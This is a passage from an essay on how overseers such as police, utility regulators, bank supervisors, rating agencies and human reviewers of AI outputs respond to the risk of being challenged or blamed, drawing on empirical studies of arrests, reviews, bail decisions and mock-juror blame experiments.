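The finding about dropped accusations is more useful because it concerns what people fear rather than how much medicine they practise. Emergency doctors changed their behaviour after a complaint that cost them no money and ended in their favour. A law that makes challenges less expensive to lose, or easier to win, may therefore leave much of the fear in place. For example, safe harbours based on medical guidelines protect a doctor who followed the recommended procedure, but if the doctor still has to spend two years proving it, ordering an extra scan may still seem easier.

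## Do police, regulators and other supervisors retreat when challenged?

A police officer on patrol is more clearly an overseer than most of the doctors in the malpractice studies. The officer in effect refuses permission by making an arrest and grants it by driving past. A suspect may well complain about being arrested but has no reason to complain about being left alone.

### Los Angeles officers who drove past

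The Rampart scandal of the late 1990s revealed that officers in an anti-gang squad of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had committed serious crimes, including a bank robbery and the theft of three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the department began sending every complaint against an officer to its internal affairs division. In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) uses this change and its reversal in late 2002 to test his earlier model's prediction that officials retreat when complaints become more dangerous to them.

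Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997, and dismissed 60 in 1998. Even a groundless complaint could harm an officer's career, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months. Many officers believed that gang members were organising complaints against the most effective officers.

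Arrests per reported crime fell 40% between 1998 and 2002. Officers called their approach "drive and wave". In November 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its 1998 level. For more serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, the rate fell 29% and then recovered about half of that drop.

The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county, did not change how it oversaw its officers, and after 1998 its overall arrest rate varied by no more than 4%. There was no comparable fall in arrests at its nine stations surrounded by LAPD territory, or in arrests inside the city by other agencies, such as the highway patrol. A change in crime across Los Angeles would probably have affected arrests by all these agencies.

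In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake, and 58% said a complaint from the public had harmed their career. When researchers asked again in 2009, the figures had fallen to 65% and 23%.

The scandal itself could have caused the decline, for example by making residents less willing to help the police. Prendergast replies that arrests fell mainly from 2000, well after the scandal broke, and that the public could hardly have reacted to the 2002 change, which the department did not publicise. But the rebound could also be due to William Bratton, who had become chief of the LAPD only weeks before the change and had made his name in New York by cracking down on minor offences. A new chief who wanted more active policing could have raised arrests under either complaints system, though his arrival can't explain the earlier fall.

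The theory also predicts that officers will retreat most from crimes such as drug dealing, where no victim will complain that they did nothing, but the evidence for this is weak. Narcotics arrests fell by 40 to 45%, compared with 34% for other crimes, and Prendergast found that the difference was inconsistent across individual stations. He suggests that even when a crime has a victim, the victim has little influence over the police. In early 2005, only nine of the 71 complaints of neglected duty that the department upheld concerned a failure to investigate properly. His suggestion is plausible, but it also explains away a result that might have counted against the theory.

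Fewer arrests are not necessarily bad, since some of the lost arrests may have depended on abuse. After 2002, officers' use of force rose by over a third relative to serious crime, and the department upheld hardly any complaints from the public. Between 2007 and 2009 it upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling. But murders in LAPD territory rose 49% between 1998 and 2002, while staying flat in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast thinks the retreat contributed, although murders in neighbouring cities rose 17% over the same period, and the murder rate in LAPD territory had been falling unusually fast before 1998.

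### Why many Chicago officers kept working

Research from Chicago seems to conflict with these findings because it separates the effect of oversight from the effect of public outrage. Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023) includes a study with Bocar Ba of two unexpected court rulings that increased oversight of the police but attracted almost no public attention. Officers' reported misconduct fell afterwards, while crime and officers' activity did not change. But after a major scandal, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose without an equivalent rise in arrests. Rivera and Ba argue that earlier researchers, who relied on scandals, had confused the two effects. An earlier version of the study, *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera 2019), used memos in which the police union warned its members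 about complaints. Serious complaints fell, again with no change in crime or effort.

Prendergast's 2021 model offers a way to reconcile the two cities. An officer can ignore a suspect, deal with them properly, or use excessive force, which makes an arrest more likely. Let S be the penalty an officer can expect after an encounter that looks abusive, and V the penalty they can expect for ignoring a crime. R is what the officer gains from doing the job properly, after subtracting the effort, and G is the extra gain from using force. Finally, m is the chance that a proper encounter gets out of hand or that investigators mistake it for abuse. An officer who intends to behave properly gets out of the car only if

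mS ≤ R + V,

and prefers proper conduct to excessive force only if

(1 − 2m)S ≥ G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 1, V is 0, G is 2 and m is 20%. If S is between about 3.3 and 5, the officer makes arrests without abuse. If S rises to 10, the officer drives past without making an arrest. But if m is only 5%, the officer behaves well at any S between about 2.2 and 20. Strict oversight is therefore much safer when overseers can protect themselves by doing the job properly. The Los Angeles officers who feared punishment for honest mistakes thought that doing the job properly wouldn't protect them.

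Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, studied how Chicago's officers reacted to a 2014 court ruling that made records of police misconduct public. Complaints fell by 37% to 60%. Officers also made fewer arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal, and those with no complaints the previous year improved most. After the president of the police union wrote to members about the ruling, officers with many complaints showed signs of withdrawing from police work. The two groups may have reacted differently because officers with clean records could hope to avoid complaints by being careful, while those with bad records may have expected trouble from any arrest.

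The same oversight can also have opposite effects at different times. In Chicago, chance largely determined which supervisor handled a complaint, and some supervisors were much more willing than others to open a full investigation. Jordan and Kim's *Strengthening police oversight* (2025) found that officers assigned to the tougher supervisors went on to make more arrests before a scandal, but that the effect reversed afterwards. Another Chicago study, by Rozema and Schanzenbach, found that officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld a complaint against them, with no sign that they had disengaged (summarised in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*).

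The largest retreats followed publicized investigations. Devi and Fryer report that contacts between Chicago police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after an investigation was announced. Seattle's police also made far fewer stops after coming under federal investigation in 2011, but Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found no detectable effect on public safety. Some of the stops that Seattle's officers gave up out of fear may not have been worth making.

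### Regulators who keep the company quiet

Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) studies the regulation of electricity companies. Its title comes from the economist George Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify the firms they regulate because they hope to work for them later. Laws had since closed off most of those jobs, but Leaver argues that regulators still care what other employers and fellow professionals think of them, and that this is enough to make them pacify firms.

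In her model, a regulator must choose whether to be tough or generous to a company. It should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only a signal of them, which is more reliable for abler regulators. The company lets it be known that it will publicise any mistaken tough decision and say nothing about generous ones.

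Suppose that half of regulators are able and read the signal correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If they all follow their own judgment, an outsider who sees a generous decision still thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator is able. A tough decision raises this to 60% if it proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. After a tough decision, the outsider's estimate will therefore average 56% for an able regulator (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%) and 44% for a less able one. Since a generous decision leaves the estimate at 50%, less able regulators can protect their reputation by being generous, while able ones gain from having their tough decisions examined.

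In Leaver's solution, however, less able regulators sometimes follow their judgment and sometimes defer. If they always deferred, outsiders would treat every tough decision as proof of ability, and a less able regulator would then want to make one. With these numbers, they start deferring once being thought able is worth more than about 3.3 times as much to them as getting the decision right. The company can encourage this deference just by publicising only the mistakes that hurt it, without bribing anybody or making false accusations.

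Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. A commission holds a formal review to decide how much a company may earn. Companies ask for reviews when their costs rise but prefer to keep the old prices when costs fall, so the commission then has to start the review itself. If it was wrong to do so, the company's accounts will reveal the mistake at the hearing.

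Commissioners serve fixed terms, and those with shorter terms will need another job sooner, so they should care more about their reputation. Leaver therefore predicted that commissions with longer terms would hold more reviews when costs were falling. The rival theory, regulatory capture, holds that companies buy regulators' favour. If so, longer terms should lead to fewer such reviews, because both sides have more time to build trust and strike deals.

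Data on 99 companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990 supported Leaver's prediction. Lengthening terms from five to six years was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review for companies whose costs had fallen most, and no change for those whose costs had risen most. In states that shortened terms, the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points.

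The records did not reliably show who had requested each review, so some of the extra reviews may have come from companies seeking higher prices. But households paid less where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year, and they should have paid more if company requests were the main explanation. Leaver estimates the saving at roughly $20 a year for an average household, but she assumes annual use of almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours. Typical American consumption was around a third of that, so a saving of $6 or $7 is more realistic.

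Longer terms also give commissioners more experience, which might make them more willing to open reviews. Leaver points out that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners could have become less experienced. She acknowledges that following individual commissioners through their terms would be a better test. Her data also contain no record of companies threatening to criticise commissioners, so the evidence for her explanation is indirect. The data are better evidence against the idea that long terms make regulators lenient.

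### Bank supervisors who kept gathering evidence

Leaver suggested that bank supervision might have the same weakness, because a bank knows more about its own finances than its supervisor. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, is a possible example. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

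Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had seen many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published in April 2023 under the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix these problems quickly. For example, they had planned to downgrade its rating for managing interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

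Supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher standard of proof and to show due process before acting. No written policy required this. Staff had learned it from internal discussions and from watching what happened to others, and they responded by collecting more evidence, which delayed action and sometimes prevented it. This closely resembles due process paranoia in arbitration, except that the staff seem to have worried more about their superiors than about a court.

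Others at the Federal Reserve disputed this account. Barr attributed the change in culture largely to the period when his predecessor, Randal Quarles, ran supervision, and Quarles rejected the charge. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, objected that the review was the work of a single board member and relied on a few unnamed interviewees. She called for an independent investigation. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found in April 2023 that supervisors had been too slow to escalate the bank's problems. That finding supports Barr's account of what happened but doesn't establish why. The supervisors may have been slow because they underestimated the danger, not because they were deferring to the bank, and the review itself describes them as failing to appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become.

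Bowman took over Barr's post in 2025. That autumn, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on banks' procedures and paperwork. In October, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed limiting formal criticism of banks mainly to matters that could seriously harm their finances. Supporters can argue that an examiner is more likely to press three important findings than 31. But a bank will also be able to contest a criticism by arguing that the matter isn't serious enough, and an examiner who expects that argument may again wait for more evidence.

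### From safety rules to recalls

Some overseers respond to challenge by changing how they act. A law Congress passed in 1966 led to the federal agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose main task was to write rules that would make all new cars safer. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the agency largely gave up writing such rules during the 1970s and turned to recalls, in which manufacturers have to fix defects in cars they have already sold.

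They give much of the blame to the courts. Manufacturers could challenge a new rule before it took effect, and judges examined the agency's technical reasoning closely. In 1972 a court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because it did not specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court blocked important parts of a rule on truck brakes. Judges were much more accommodating when the agency ordered recalls, because a broken wheel was easy to understand and the agency didn't have to predict the effects of a technology that few people had used.

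Recalls were therefore the safer way for the agency to be firm with manufacturers, but Mashaw and Harfst doubt that they saved many lives. Drivers cause far more crashes than defective parts do, and a rule requiring better restraints protects people whatever caused the crash. A supervisor who only counted the agency's interventions could have missed this retreat.

Politics could also explain why the agency came to write fewer rules and order more recalls. In the early 1970s its rules led to cars that wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring it. The same law strengthened recalls by making manufacturers repair defects free of charge. The agency would therefore have had good reasons to change course even if it had never lost in court. Mashaw and Harfst discuss these events too,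 but a history of one agency can't show how much each cause contributed.

Other scholars question whether defeat in court usually has such lasting effects. William Jordan, in *Ossification Revisited* (2000), examined rules that a federal appeals court in Washington had sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found that the agencies generally achieved their aims anyway. But he studied only rules that agencies had already written, so his evidence can't reveal the ones they never attempted.

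The vehicle agency could also be challenged for regulating too little. When it abandoned its requirement for automatic restraints in 1981, insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified the decision. The government issued a new version of the requirement the following year. Unlike most crash victims, insurers had the money and the motive to contest a decision that was wrongly permissive.

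### Rating agencies and the opposite mistake

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A high rating is somewhat like a permission, because some investors are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. The borrower usually pays for its own rating and can switch to another agency, which gives agencies a reason to be generous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

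Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies, as they might after losing money on an overrated bond. Borrowers with unfairly low ratings gained no comparable right. The law therefore increased the agencies' legal risk from being too generous but not from being too harsh, so the theory predicts that they would become stricter.

Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that rating agencies gave companies' bonds lower ratings after the Act than before it. The agencies also issued more false warnings, meaning they more often gave a speculative rating (one that signals a substantial risk of default) to a company that did not default within a year.

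A stricter overseer can be expected to issue more false warnings, which can be worthwhile if it also catches more real dangers. But Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate, and investors reacted less to downgrades than before, which suggests they took downgrades less seriously. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by lowering ratings without learning more about the companies they rated.

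The economy was also recovering from the crisis, and fewer companies default in a recovery, so some warnings would have turned out false even if agencies had not changed their standards. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang controlled for economic conditions and companies' finances, and the results remained. They also found stronger effects in industries where Fitch, a smaller competitor, had little business. They argue that Moody's and Standard & Poor's care more about their reputation in those industries because the two agencies have less need to compete for customers. This suggests that reputation played a role, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from fear of being sued. After the embarrassment of 2008, agencies might have become stricter even without the new law.

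### Who could challenge which error?

The cases can be sorted by who was in a position to attack a strict decision and who could attack a lenient one.

| Overseer | Who could challenge strictness | Who could challenge leniency | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police, 1998–2002 | Suspects, with every complaint investigated | Victims, rarely with success | Fewer arrests |
| State utility commissions | Electricity companies | Customers, who seldom knew enough | Fewer reviews where terms were short |
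| Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors | The bank and the supervisors' own superiors | Almost nobody until the bank failed | Slow action |
| Vehicle safety agency | Manufacturers, in court | Insurers and safety groups, less often | Fewer rules, more recalls |
| Rating agencies after 2010 | Borrowers, with little legal recourse | Investors, who could sue more easily | Lower ratings, more false warnings |

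All five cases fit the direction the theory predicts. Where strictness attracted most of the challenges, overseers became more lenient, or at least avoided the decisions most open to challenge. The rating agencies became stricter when the law exposed them to lawsuits over leniency. But these are cases that scholars found interesting, not a fair sample of overseers, and it is easy to decide who had the power to challenge whom once the outcome is known. Silicon Valley Bank could have gone in a different row, because a supervisor who overlooks a failing bank can expect severe public blame, which ought to encourage strictness. The theory fits this case only if supervisors worried more about an argument with the bank or their superiors next week than about a failure that might come years later, when somebody else might be in charge.

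Chicago is harder to explain. Oversight of its police increased and suspects still had the most reason to complain, yet officers kept working after the less publicized changes. What they did depended both on which errors people could challenge and on whether the officers believed careful work would protect them.

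## Do people who check AI decisions defer to the AI to avoid blame?

An AI system flags a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist who checks it sees no bleeding. If she overrides the flag and the patient does have a bleed, his lawyers can show that she dismissed a warning. If she accepts a false flag, the patient has another scan and probably never learns that she doubted the need for it. If she and the AI both miss a bleed, she can at least point out that a system built to find bleeds did not detect it either.

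An AI's output often leaves a record, while a colleague's passing doubt may not. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. The article also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, says radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

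Fear of blame gives reviewers a motive to defer to the AI only if people judge them more harshly for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly accepting its decision. The evidence on how people assign blame is much better than the evidence on how reviewers respond to it.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule an AI

Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI would expose themselves to lawsuits. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in an online experiment with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a doctor who consulted the hospital's AI system before treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The patient came to harm in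 every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table groups the average ratings from both experiments by the dose the patient received.

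| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (2020 experiment) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times higher (2020) | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Standard (2023 experiment) | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Five times higher (2023) | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. Participants cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. A doctor who received unusual advice therefore gained nothing by giving the standard dose instead, contrary to the scholars' warning. The pattern was the same in 2023, but the AI's recommendation raised the rating by only 0.42 points, about a third as much. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, which is fair for the direction of the effect, but its size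 also matters to a doctor deciding how much to fear overriding the AI.

Medical experts may be no more forgiving of an override than jurors are. German courts rely heavily on doctors they appoint as experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German doctors. They were more lenient overall, but they still rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03).

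Hindsight probably explains part of this. Because the patient always came to harm, doctors who had rejected the AI's advice seemed to have been wrong to do so. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants thought better of doctors who had followed bad advice than of doctors who had rejected good advice.

In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 652 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. One version of each story involved no AI. In the others, the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants were told how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives the results for the brain bleed. With no AI in the story, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had missed the bleed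 too, 50% did, and when the AI had found it, nearly 75% did.

So overriding a correct flag made the radiologist look much worse, but agreeing with the AI hardly helped her. With about 130 people reading each version, a gap of six points could easily be chance. These results give a radiologist more reason to fear being blamed for ignoring a warning than to hope that agreeing with the AI will reduce her blame.

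Information about the AI's mistakes made participants more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often scans it calls normal are actually abnormal, only a third sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is close to perfect until they learn about its mistakes, and then have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. This explains leniency towards a radiologist who overruled the AI, but not towards one who agreed with it. Perhaps participants inferred from the error rate that such bleeds are hard for anyone to see.

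### Does careful work protect the reviewer?

In 2026 the same team tested whether blame depends on how the radiologist reaches her decision. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a case in which the AI correctly flags bleeding on a brain scan, the radiologist misses it, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers permanent brain damage. Of the 282 participants, 142 read that she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of them (75%) blamed her. The other 140 read that she had looked at the scan both before and after seeing the result, and 74 of them (53%) blamed her.

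That 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that a second reading can remove most of the extra blame for overriding the AI, even though the patient is harmed just as much. Officers in Chicago seem to have kept working when they believed careful work would protect them, and a radiologist who knew about this result might likewise feel freer to disagree with the AI.

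It is less clear why the second reading helps. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd because the radiologist in the story had overruled the machine. Participants may have thought that two readings are more careful than one. The experiment also does not cover cases in which the AI misses the problem, as AJMC (2026), a health-care publication, observes.

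Mock jurors in all these studies read a short description of a case, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The radiology experiments didn't test how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepts an AI's false alarm and sends a healthy patient for more tests. Patients seldom sue over an unnecessary scan, so radiologists already had more to fear from missing a bleed long before they used AI.

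The formula for the refusal threshold shows why this matters, if overriding the flag counts as a refusal. Suppose accepting a false flag brings blame 5% of the time (an invented figure) and missing a bleed brings blame 56% of the time. A radiologist who cares only about blame will then clear the scan when she is more than 92% sure that it is normal (0.56 / 0.61). If a missed bleed brings blame 75% of the time instead, the threshold rises to 94%. The flag makes little difference because the threshold was already so high. In a job where both errors had brought blame 56% of the time, raising the figure for wrong refusals to 75% would move the threshold from 50% to 57%.

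### The human as crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots only moments to work out what was happening. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

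Several experiments fit Elish's account. Half of Bernstein's participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people imagined approving loans with either a colleague or an AI system, then learned that things had gone badly. They assigned themselves more responsibility when their partner was an AI.

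Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens as the human has less control over decisions. They had 274 people oversee a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. An AI system left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or only one. Participants with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with all six did.

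An AI also seems to be a slightly worse scapegoat than a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and the adviser whose advice the decision-maker had followed, with higher scores putting more of it on the adviser. For selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for human advisers and 35.7 for AI advisers, a real but tiny difference.

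A moral crumple zone can discourage deference, because a reviewer who gets the blame for accepting a bad output has less reason to accept one she doubts. The mock jurors did blame the radiologist more for a wrong override, which favours deference. But where reviewers take all the blame for a mistake whether they accept the AI's answer or override it, fear alone gives them no reason to prefer that answer to their own. They are more like the Los Angeles officers who feared punishment for honest mistakes, and they may try to avoid the job altogether.

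### What judges did when a recommendation covered them

Bail judges in Kentucky provide some of the best evidence on how overseers behave. They decide, usually within a few minutes, whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. In 2011 a court officer could tell the judge over the phone whether the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested was low, moderate or high. The rating came from a points-based checklist, not from machine learning. That June, a new state law recommended that judges demand no money from anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change the scoring.

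A judge who already knew that a defendant was a moderate risk therefore learned nothing new about the danger. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this to test whether recommendations affect judges only by informing them or also by shielding them from blame. If recommendations only inform judges, the law should have changed nothing. But a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can deflect some of the public anger by saying that the state recommended the release. If judges care about that, the law should have made them more lenient.

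Here is an example of the second theory with invented numbers. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if the judge demands no money, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 4. The expected loss from demanding no money is then 0.8. Demanding money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.5 and the judge demands money. If the recommendation halves the blame, the expected loss from demanding no money falls to 0.4, and the judge lets the defendant go without paying.

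Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges demanded no money in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. That share rose by about 15 percentage points afterwards, with no similar rise in high-risk cases. Some of the increase may have come from the information in the risk rating, because the law also required judges to consider the rating, which they had previously ignored in about a fifth of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

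Novelty is unlikely to explain why judges followed the recommendations, because Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. Haste is also an unlikely explanation, because a judge could override a recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". But judges may have complied because the recommendation came from the legislature and they thought they should respect its wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them. Albright's two theories don't distinguish that motive from fear of blame. The 2025 abstract attributes the effect to reduced liability, while Albright's abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website refers more cautiously to "the cost of certain decisions".

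The result also doesn't have to mean that judges deferred. Some may have believed all along that a defendant should be released without money bail, and set it only to protect themselves. For them, the recommendation made it safer to follow their own judgment. Albright's data record only what judges decided, so they don't show how many deferred and how many were relieved.

Judicial elections offer another test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Trust in the algorithm is unlikely to rise and fall with elections, so fear of blame is a better explanation.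 But a judge who wants to look tough before an election will detain more people whatever the algorithm recommends, which would look like deference. The evidence for deference would be stronger if judges also became more likely to follow recommendations to release people before an election.

### Many reviewers override, and some do so out of fear

Judges often override algorithms, which would be surprising if fear usually made them defer. Even after Kentucky's law, judges demanded money bail in more than half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the scores. The incarceration result is compatible with Albright's finding if many of the people excused from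 paying would have found the money anyway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, also describes frequent overrides in real courts. In one laboratory study it covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Concern about how they look to others can also make people reject an AI's advice. Almog and colleagues, who studied the tennis officials, mention two other experiments by David Almog. In one, concern for their image led people to disregard AI recommendations even though other people's opinions had no effect on their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Professionals may worry that accepting the AI's answer makes them look replaceable or lazy.

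Pressure from the people affected by a decision can also lead a reviewer to depart from the AI's recommendation. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings of their staff. They tended to protect their working relationships instead. An employee can keep arguing with the manager about a low rating, whereas overruling an algorithm leads to no such argument. These managers gave way to their staff, much as the regulators in Leaver's model gave way to the companies they regulated.

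### Reviewers may simply believe the AI

Even when reviewers do follow an AI, the reason can be automation bias rather than fear of blame. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong mark. They told some experts that an AI had given the mark and others that a person had. When the mark was too harsh, experts who thought it came from an AI gave corrected marks that were 22% further from the fair mark than those of experts who thought it came from a person. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

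Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to experts seeing the AI as more able and more responsible for the mark. Perceived ability relates to trust, but perceived responsibility is closer to blame, since an expert who sees the AI as responsible for the mark may feel less need to correct it. The two motives are hard to separate, even in a study designed to examine how people respond to AI errors.

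People also rely on AI when nobody can blame them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer once they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not remove this effect, but it made them more likely to override the advice, and their answers improved. Higher stakes can therefore make people less deferential when they are rewarded for being right.

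Some people may follow an AI because disagreeing with it feels awkward. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations on moral dilemmas influenced people about as much as human social pressure did when the AI gave reasons, and less when it didn't. The paper cites research suggesting that people conform partly because they are uncomfortable disagreeing with a machine that appears to reason. The study was small, and moral dilemmas are unlike brain scans, but a reviewer who dislikes disagreeing might accept an AI's output even if nobody else would ever know.

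A low override rate, though, is poor evidence that people fear blame, because accepting the AI's answer is often the right decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have done. Most made overrides that were no better than random. A judge in that group who became more deferential, for whatever reason, would probably make better decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes loan officers working with a highly accurate algorithm. The officers improved on it by correcting a small number of its mistakes, and following it was sensible in most other cases.

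Time pressure may also explain why reviewers defer to the AI, as it may for the busy arbitrators in the 2025 survey. A reviewer with 200 files to check in a morning may accept nearly all of them.

### How could an experiment tell these apart?

Researchers could show reviewers the same AI outputs, some of them wrong, and change one condition at a time. Before each decision, reviewers would privately record their estimate of the chance that the output was wrong. The bail data include no such estimates.

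| What researchers change or measure | If fear of blame is the cause | If automation bias is the cause | If time pressure is the cause | If trust is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will investigate wrong overrides | More overrides | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reviewers get twice as long | Little change | Little change | More overrides | Little change |
| Reviewers' private estimates | They accept outputs they doubt | They believe wrong outputs | They have barely formed a view | They believe outputs that are usually right |

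The researchers would have to keep the reward for accuracy constant, since paying people to be right also changes how often they override. They should also vary the penalty for wrongly accepting an output. If reviewers override more often when that penalty rises, they are responding to whichever error is more dangerous to them, as the theory of one-sided challenge predicts.

A simpler design is to hide the source of the output. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked earlier readings of mammograms from 220 women, and knew whether the earlier reader was a person or an AI for only half of the cases. A difference between the halves would show that the source matters, but not whether radiologists trust the AI more or expect more blame for contradicting it, because knowing the source could affect both.

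The pattern of reviewers' errors can also help show whether they defer out of fear. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) studies baseball umpires whose calls players can refer to an automated system. It uses signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell two things apart and how much evidence they need before acting. Suppose someone reviewing an AI's outputs normally overrides 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. If those figures fall to 40% and 4%, the reviewer can still tell good from bad about as well as before but needs more evidence to override, as we would expect if they were afraid. If the figures change to 40% and 10%, the reviewer has become worse at spotting bad outputs, perhaps because of haste. Automation bias could produce either pattern, so researchers would still need to vary how much blame reviewers face.

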